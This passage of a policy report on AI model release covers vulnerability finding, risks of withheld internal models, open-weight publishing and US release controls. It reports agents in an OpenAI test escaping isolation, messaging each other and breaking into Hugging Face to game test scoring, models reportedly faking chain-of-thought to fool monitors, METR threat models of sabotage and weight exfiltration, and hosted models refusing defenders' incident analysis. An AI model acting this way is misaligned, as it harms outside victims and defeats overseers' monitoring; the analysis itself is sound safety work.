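Some of the unpatched reports don't need a patch. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be genuine, but they had checked only about 17% of the total. That rate also counts as genuine any duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. VulnCheck reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Claude also tends to overstate severity. In an analysis that Cornelißen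 cites, it rated 91.5% of its finds high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Anthropic is also limited by how much people can review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had been able to check only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates by hand. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. Those projects get warnings sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking. Curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it gets so many.

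VulnCheck had warned that the longer vulnerabilities sat unfixed, the more likely someone else was to find them first. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to 1,670 in November. If most of the duplicates are such independent finds, other people are quickly discovering what Mythos Preview found privately, and some of them will be attackers who don't report what they find.

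### How both pictures can be true

Mosk and VulnCheck looked at different software. The launch partners in Mosk's data are mostly huge companies working on their own products, whose flaws don't appear in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger covers open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mosk's data may show the same divide, since the Linux Foundation, the launch partner that supports open-source projects, disclosed about 9 flaws a month before the launch and about 10 a month over the summer.

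They also started counting at different points in the process. Mosk's data usually includes a flaw only once a vendor publishes it, often with a fix, so a company can look fast even if it has a thousand unfixed flaws in a private queue. A suspected flaw enters Anthropic's ledger as soon as Claude reports it, so a project can look slow because of reports that nobody has checked or that turn out to be wrong. These different starting points explain more of the disagreement than bias does, although VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial reason to be severe.

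In the head-start formula, defenders' speed m would be high for Mozilla and low for a volunteer with 50 reports to read, even though the same model found the flaws. Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws is reasonable for a company with a security team. But at the current rate of patching, many open-source projects will miss it unless they get help with repairs.

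## Risks from models that are held back from the public

A developer that delays a model's release usually keeps using it internally. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on release policy, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. That was 42 days before it announced the model and 105 days before the public got one of the same class. The delay kept the model away from ordinary criminals, but a thief could still have stolen the weights, an employee could have misused the model, or the model could have done damage on its own on Anthropic's computers.

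### METR's argument for earlier tests

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that safety tests tied to public release come too late for these risks. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which researchers have to handle securely long before it leads to any product.

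Theft is the hardest of these risks to reverse. A company can end internal misuse by stopping its staff from using the model, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore considers training a model less reversible than offering it to customers through an API.

The model itself may also pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR gives the examples of an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights out of the company, or persuades or coerces people into helping it. This could start during training, months ahead of a test scheduled for the week before launch.

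METR believes that secrecy makes all of this worse, because the public bears a risk it doesn't know about. Suppose a company has an image generator that can fake a photograph of anything. People who don't know it exists have less reason to be sceptical of photographs, so they are easier to fool if someone misuses it.

METR still wants developers to test models before release, but says they should also forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before most staff can use it. It wants them to secure the weights before building anything stronger, monitor internal use, and publish their rules for making these decisions. METR concedes that secrecy about a model gives it some protection, but thinks a company can publish its rules without publishing everything about its models.

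### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early 2025, concerns about models held back from the public were mostly about what might happen. Eighteen months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The internal research model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and OpenAI had never planned to release it.

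The test was ExploitGym, a very hard set of hacking problems. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and ran them without the filters it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they had found, and began attacking outside systems.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it. The people leading that response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, so the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 10 and 13 July.

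Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

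The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI (2026) says the agents also entered four accounts on other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but did not affect the company's customer data.

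Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honest work. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether the work was honest, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

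Some of the problems may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Some agents declined to join in, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data.

### What the intrusion says about internal use

A test tied to release could not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI was not planning to release the main model. The harm came from a safety test of the kind OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. METR's advice to test earlier is still sound, but a test of hacking ability needs secure containment, particularly if it rewards a model for persistence.

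OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to these tests. When it later ran the problems with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation.

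The victim was also at a disadvantage because it didn't know the model existed. Hugging Face, which analysed the attack with an open-weight model, suggested in its announcement that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. No public information would have led it to suspect an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

This doesn't show that OpenAI should have released the model. Customers would have used it with more safeguards, but some of them would have been trying to attack people. The intrusion also didn't result from a delayed release, since OpenAI wasn't holding back a finished product. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more useful comparison because OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July, and within days copies with fewer safeguards were taking part in the intrusion. The safeguards and the task probably mattered more than whether the model was public.

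Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. In August it disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organisation's system. The model had reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. That total includes agents that faked results as well as agents that escaped from tests, so it is a poor measure of how often serious intrusions happen.

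### Which safeguards start before release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not require most safeguards until release. A model rated High for some danger needs them before deployment. Only a model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. GPT-5.6 was rated High, so the framework did not require its safeguards until release.

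On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next major model, Astra, might warrant a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

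The table shows when OpenAI's main safeguards begin.

| Safeguard | When it applies at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Isolated computers for running code that a model writes | From training onwards, with stricter isolation since the intrusion |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Since August, all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above; before that, only some internal work |
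| Safeguards for a High rating | From release |
| Safeguards for a Critical rating | From development onwards |
| Filters on customers' hacking requests | From release, and switched off for the July tests |

The wider monitoring uses a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it checks. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Filters on hacking requests are harder to extend to internal use, because a test of how well a model can hack is useless if the model refuses to try.

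OpenAI has since moved further towards METR's position. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines for doing this are early and not yet a fixed procedure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release.

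Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use was the kind of early check that METR wants. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Anthropic cited what would happen if one developer paused alone. Some legal duties also begin only at release, such as California's requirement to publish a transparency report.

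### The case against a long delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a model can do harm if the company keeps using it and building better ones. The gap between the company's models and those available to everyone else then grows. Governments and the public see only the older models, so they may underestimate how fast AI is improving and prepare too late. The company's staff, and perhaps a few officials, have the strongest AI to themselves, which gives them a lot of power. Outside researchers can't use the newest models to work on safety.

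The main risk the essay describes comes from AI that does AI research. If a company uses a model with bad goals to build its successor, the successor may have bad goals too, and may be better at hiding them. A test before the successor's release would come after the model had already built it. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. For models that can do most AI research by themselves, it even recommends reversing the usual order and releasing a model to the public before the company uses it for research.

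A company that holds back a model could still reduce secrecy by announcing what the model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The essay argues that showing a model to selected outsiders may not be enough, because wide use reveals abilities that those outsiders miss. That is plausible, but an announcement gives governments at least some of the warning they need, with much less risk of misuse than a release.

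The strongest reason for delay is that release gives dangerous abilities to people who had no other way to get them. Commey works out which groups gain most by assuming that a group's members find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a member still has no substitute after t years, and so would have gained something new from an immediate release, is e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates, the chance after one year is 39% for a well-resourced attacker (λ = 0.95) and 50% for an ordinary defender (λ = 0.70). A casual attacker who can't build or steal a substitute has a rate near zero, so the chance is close to 100%.

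In this example, release helps ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps casual attackers most of all. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage casual attackers could do. The essay says that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos Preview as quite low, but says the trade-off may become real for later models. It also says biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, though a developer can refuse biological requests with less harm to defenders.

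Release can also speed up the race between developers. Rivals can use a public model to automate their research or train their models on its answers, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. That guess is hard to accept without more evidence, because the essay treats automated AI research as the dangerous step, and release would let more companies automate their research. A developer could block customers from using the model for such research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. But the developer would then keep the model's most powerful use to itself, which is part of what the essay objects to.

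### Staff concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

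The sources are anonymous, and the report gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how bad the problem is or what share of employees are worried. But OpenAI's own account of July makes the basic claim believable. The most troubling detail is that some of the strongest models reportedly hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the monitors. OpenAI's improved defences rely partly on reading that reasoning, but they also inspect the model's actions and internal activity, which may be harder to fake.

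Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders only products built on them, for example in science and mathematics. Several people feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a serious objection to the internal-only plan. Withholding a model works if the danger comes from customers who would misuse it. But if the developer can't control the model, the plan leaves it running on the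 company's own computers, where it may be helping to build its successor.

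## Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only release decision a developer can't reverse, but it helps defenders in ways that hosted services don't. Whether it helps them more than it helps attackers depends largely on what each group could already do without the model.

### After the weights are public

Two of OpenAI's releases in 2025 show the difference. In April it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put everyone back on an earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a correction, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have, as *Open Technical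 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A published model's safeguards are also easy to remove. Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, so anyone running the model can leave them out. Removing refusals takes a little more work because the developer trained them into the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The model can write these examples, so an attacker doesn't have to collect them.

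After a single skilled person or team strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result, people with no technical training can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Training a model further on harmless data sometimes makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model to answer insurance questions may make it less safe without noticing. The original developer won't notice either, because it can't see how anyone uses the copies.

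Fixes to an open model reach only the people who install them. According to Tse and colleagues, a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many products built on it, and each product's developer has to adopt the update. When the flaw hurts the person or company running the model, such as a bank whose chatbot leaks data, the main obstacle is the effort of installing the update. But someone using the model to write malware has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse.

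### Inspection, privacy and independence

Outside researchers can study a published model much more closely than a hosted one. They can examine its internal activity, retrain it, and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Inspecting weights is harder than inspecting open-source code, because weights are billions of numbers and nobody can find a hidden flaw just by reading them. Without the training data, outsiders also can't repeat the training to check the developer's claims about it.

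Running a model locally keeps the user's data away from the provider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that organisations can depend on a published model because no provider can change or discontinue it. A security team that has tested its tools with one version can keep using that version for years.

Hugging Face needed this independence in July 2026, after agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. The company wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened from records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the company's response team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused the requests because they contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's communications. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that treated the material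 as part of an attack.

The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis there, so no evidence had to leave the company. The team extracted the technical traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere and identified which credentials the intruder had reached.

The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders during an emergency, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and nobody has run the same analysis with different models to see how much time GLM-5.2 saved. The company recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run locally for work that the hosted ones reject.

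Commey suggests that a developer could provide such a backup without making the model public, either by supplying a private copy or by offering identified emergency responders a hosted mode with fewer restrictions and tamper-evident logs. The hosted mode would still send sensitive evidence to an outside company, and responders would need to be approved in advance, since they can't wait for approval while an intruder is in their systems. For most organisations, a published model is probably still the only capable one they can get a copy of. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models, so the incident is a better argument for having some capable open models than for publishing the strongest ones.

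### Marginal risk

A published model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing substitutes. Publishing a model that explains an attack adds little risk if people can find the same explanation with any search engine, even if the model's answer looks alarming. The marginal risk may be large if the model lets a beginner carry out an attack that previously took an expert.

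How much publishing a model's weights helps an attacker depends on which other models the attacker can get to do the same job. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2. Someone with unrestricted use of the US models would gain nothing from Kimi K3, but an attacker whom US companies would block from their hosted models might gain quite a lot, because the best alternative was GLM-5.2.

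Marginal risk can also stay low at every release while total risk grows. Suppose developers accept any new open model that adds no more than 5% to the harm people could do with existing ones. After ten releases that each add the full 5%, people could do 63% more harm than at the start. A company that publishes just after a rival can truthfully report almost no marginal risk, even if the two releases together have added a lot. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of past releases as well as testing each new model.

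### Whom withholding delays

Commey measures how much access to a capability different groups have while a developer withholds a model. The calculation again assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate (a per year), but it discounts future access at a rate r of 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today.

Someone who gets a substitute after T years and keeps it has discounted access of e^(−rT)/r. Averaging over all possible waits replaces e^(−rT) with a/(a+r). While the developer withholds the model, the group's average discounted access is therefore:

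a/(r(a+r))

The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and adds a group that cannot get a substitute. People who can use the model from the first day get the highest possible score, 1/r, or 2.86.

| Group | Rate of finding substitutes | Average wait | Access if the developer withholds | Access if it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 1.90 | 2.86 |
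| Casual attackers | 0 | No substitute | 0 | 2.86 |

With these rates, keeping the weights private favours the well-resourced attackers, because they then have more access than ordinary defenders. This holds at any discount rate, as long as the attackers find substitutes faster than the defenders do. Publishing adds about 0.8 to the attackers' score and about 1.0 to the defenders' score.

That isn't enough to justify publishing, because casual attackers gain far more than either group. Each attacker may do only modest damage, but there could be a great many of them.

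The formula also measures only access, not what people do with it. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Publishing it then gives attackers slightly more added capability than defenders after a year (0.68 against 0.61). In another example, defenders find substitutes faster, and publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders. Nobody has measured either side's real rates, so Commey's finding that restriction favours attackers is conditional.

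The argument for publishing is stronger when a hostile government already has an equally good model. Withholding the weights then doesn't reduce the government's ability, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey finds that publishing is better in this case if its yearly benefits, minus the harm from extra misuse, exceed r times the one-time harm from losing control of the weights. In Commey's baseline that one-time harm is 0.38 units of welfare, so the net benefit has to exceed 0.13 units a year. The wider benefits of openness (0.26) are only slightly larger than the harm from extra casual misuse (0.21). Defenders would therefore have to prevent at least another 0.08 units of harm a year, and nobody knows whether they would.

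### Which policy won in 2,048 scenarios

Commey also built a fuller model to compare four policies: keeping control of access, giving defenders a head start before publishing, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing immediately with minimal restrictions. On the baseline figures, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Restriction favours well-resourced attackers on these same figures, so that finding doesn't settle which policy is best. The length of the head start means little, because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

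Commey tested how much the result depended on the baseline by running 2,048 scenarios with different values for 13 inputs, including the rate of substitution, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of openness. Another run used wider ranges.

| Best policy | Share of scenarios, main ranges | Share of scenarios, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
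| Give defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep control of access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish immediately with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of scenarios and don't measure how likely each scenario is. Controlled access does almost as well as immediate publication under the wide ranges, but its share falls to 7.7% under narrower ones. A defender of either policy could get a better result by choosing different ranges.

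How often controlled access was best depended more on the amount of casual misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of the scenarios with the least casual misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the scenarios where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. For a real release, it may therefore be more useful to find out how much harm casual attackers would do than to estimate how quickly a spy agency could find a substitute.

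Two of the assumptions favour publishing with safeguards. In every scenario, more open policies have larger benefits from things like privacy and competition, and the scenarios vary only in how much larger. Commey also assumes that removable safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of casual misuse. That is plausible if each user has to remove the safeguards, but much less so if users can easily find a version with them already removed.

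### How far open models lag behind

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the date when a closed model first performed as well as the best open one. Their results differ because the studies cover different skills.

AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in two ways in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

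Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026 on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. Epoch AI used a different set of tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so this figure doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

Open models are closer to the frontier in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model available to the public. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared.

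| Measure | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026: short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026: attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026: index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026: general ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026: general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

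Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The American model Ergo, which Amazon published in December 2026, was 175 days behind. These gaps don't count models that companies have built but not released, so open models are further behind the best private ones than these figures show.

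For an attacker, an older model that helps may be better than a newer one that refuses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Price matters too. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

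### Testing a model as an attacker would

Developers have to do most of their safety work before they publish a model's weights. Ordinary tests measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but it may behave very differently after someone retrains it. In a more realistic test, called adversarial fine-tuning, the developer deliberately trains the model to be dangerous and then measures what it can do.

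OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before publishing them in August 2025. It adapted them for biological and hacking misuse and compared the results with those of other open and closed models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the models after concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities.

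The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests the marginal risk was fairly small. But that conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's staff imitated an attacker, and attackers may improve. If someone discovers a more effective way to retrain models in 2028, it will work on the weights OpenAI published in 2025. Developers should therefore leave a larger margin for error than with a hosted model, as Tse and colleagues also recommend.

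### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The model then never learns it, so an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering the data greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one of them, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

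OpenAI tried filtering training data for gpt-oss and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, who think the details of the method may matter. Developers rarely publish enough of those details for a proper comparison. Filtering seems to work best for removing knowledge of whole scientific fields and worst for removing general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people. It also can't stop a user from pasting the removed information into a prompt.

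Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

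The model gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the filtering, so removing the data reduced the improvement by only about a sixth. The reduction was probably small because much of the skill came from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Even the filtered model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Some researchers try to remove knowledge after training instead. Tse and colleagues write that these "unlearning" methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge without erasing it. In one experiment, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. For now, leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable.

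### Hosting the model before publishing it

Several developers now host a model for a short time before they publish its weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as a practical example of staged release. However, Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards and found them weak.

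A developer can't learn how people might retrain a model just by hosting it, because users of a hosted service usually can't change the weights. The developer has to test retraining itself or give copies to testers it trusts. A short hosted stage also does little to help defenders, because users can take weeks to install a single patch. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out after 12.

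Hosting a model before publishing its weights is more useful if the developer hasn't promised to publish them on a particular date. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three groups by risk. A developer would publish the safest ones, restrict or stage the release of those with moderate risk, and hold back any that cross a serious danger threshold. Such a system works only if a developer that finds a problem during the hosted stage keeps the weights private.

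### Attacks since GLM-5.3

The publication of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 gave researchers a chance to see what happens when anyone can download a model with strong hacking ability. After a little over a month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of greater harm. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of danger.

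A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, someone with the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built using GLM-5.3 would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page.

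On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

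This fits Lambert's prediction of more attacks without a new kind of danger, and suggests that Commey is right to worry about attackers with few resources. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from published weights, because some attackers used hosted models. Separating the two would require knowing which model each attacker used, but providers have no record of people running models on their own computers.

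## Government control over release dates and access

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off users of two models it had already released, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. No federal law set out how officials should review an AI model. Europe, China and some US states have written rules, but most of them affect what developers must disclose more than when they can release a model.

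### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. The final order allows a review of up to 30 days.

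Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

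The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although several news reports said it ends at public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for 60 days, the public would wait 90 days in all.

The order binds federal agencies, not companies, and rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence for new models. Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already volunteered to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

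In the order, Trump also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that would check reported software flaws and coordinate patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These measures could matter more than the review period, since many maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can fix.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a binding directive ordering Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed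 available.

The Commerce Department issued the directive under export-control law, which can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised companies to look for hidden connections as well as direct logins, such as a sales tool that automatically sends requests to Fable 5 and might be used by a contractor abroad.

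The government published no evidence, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the cause was Amazon's report of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which US officials had helped test before the launch. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

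Export controls were an odd tool for this problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, much of the danger would have remained. The order cut off everyone only because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign.

On 26 June the government let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its users lost access. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

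Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. Officials could check the hundred American organisations given access to Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for foreign members of Project Glasswing.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. Although Anthropic made these commitments while its best public model was offline, it presented them as voluntary steps that built on nearly two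 years of cooperation.

### GPT-5.6's approved customers

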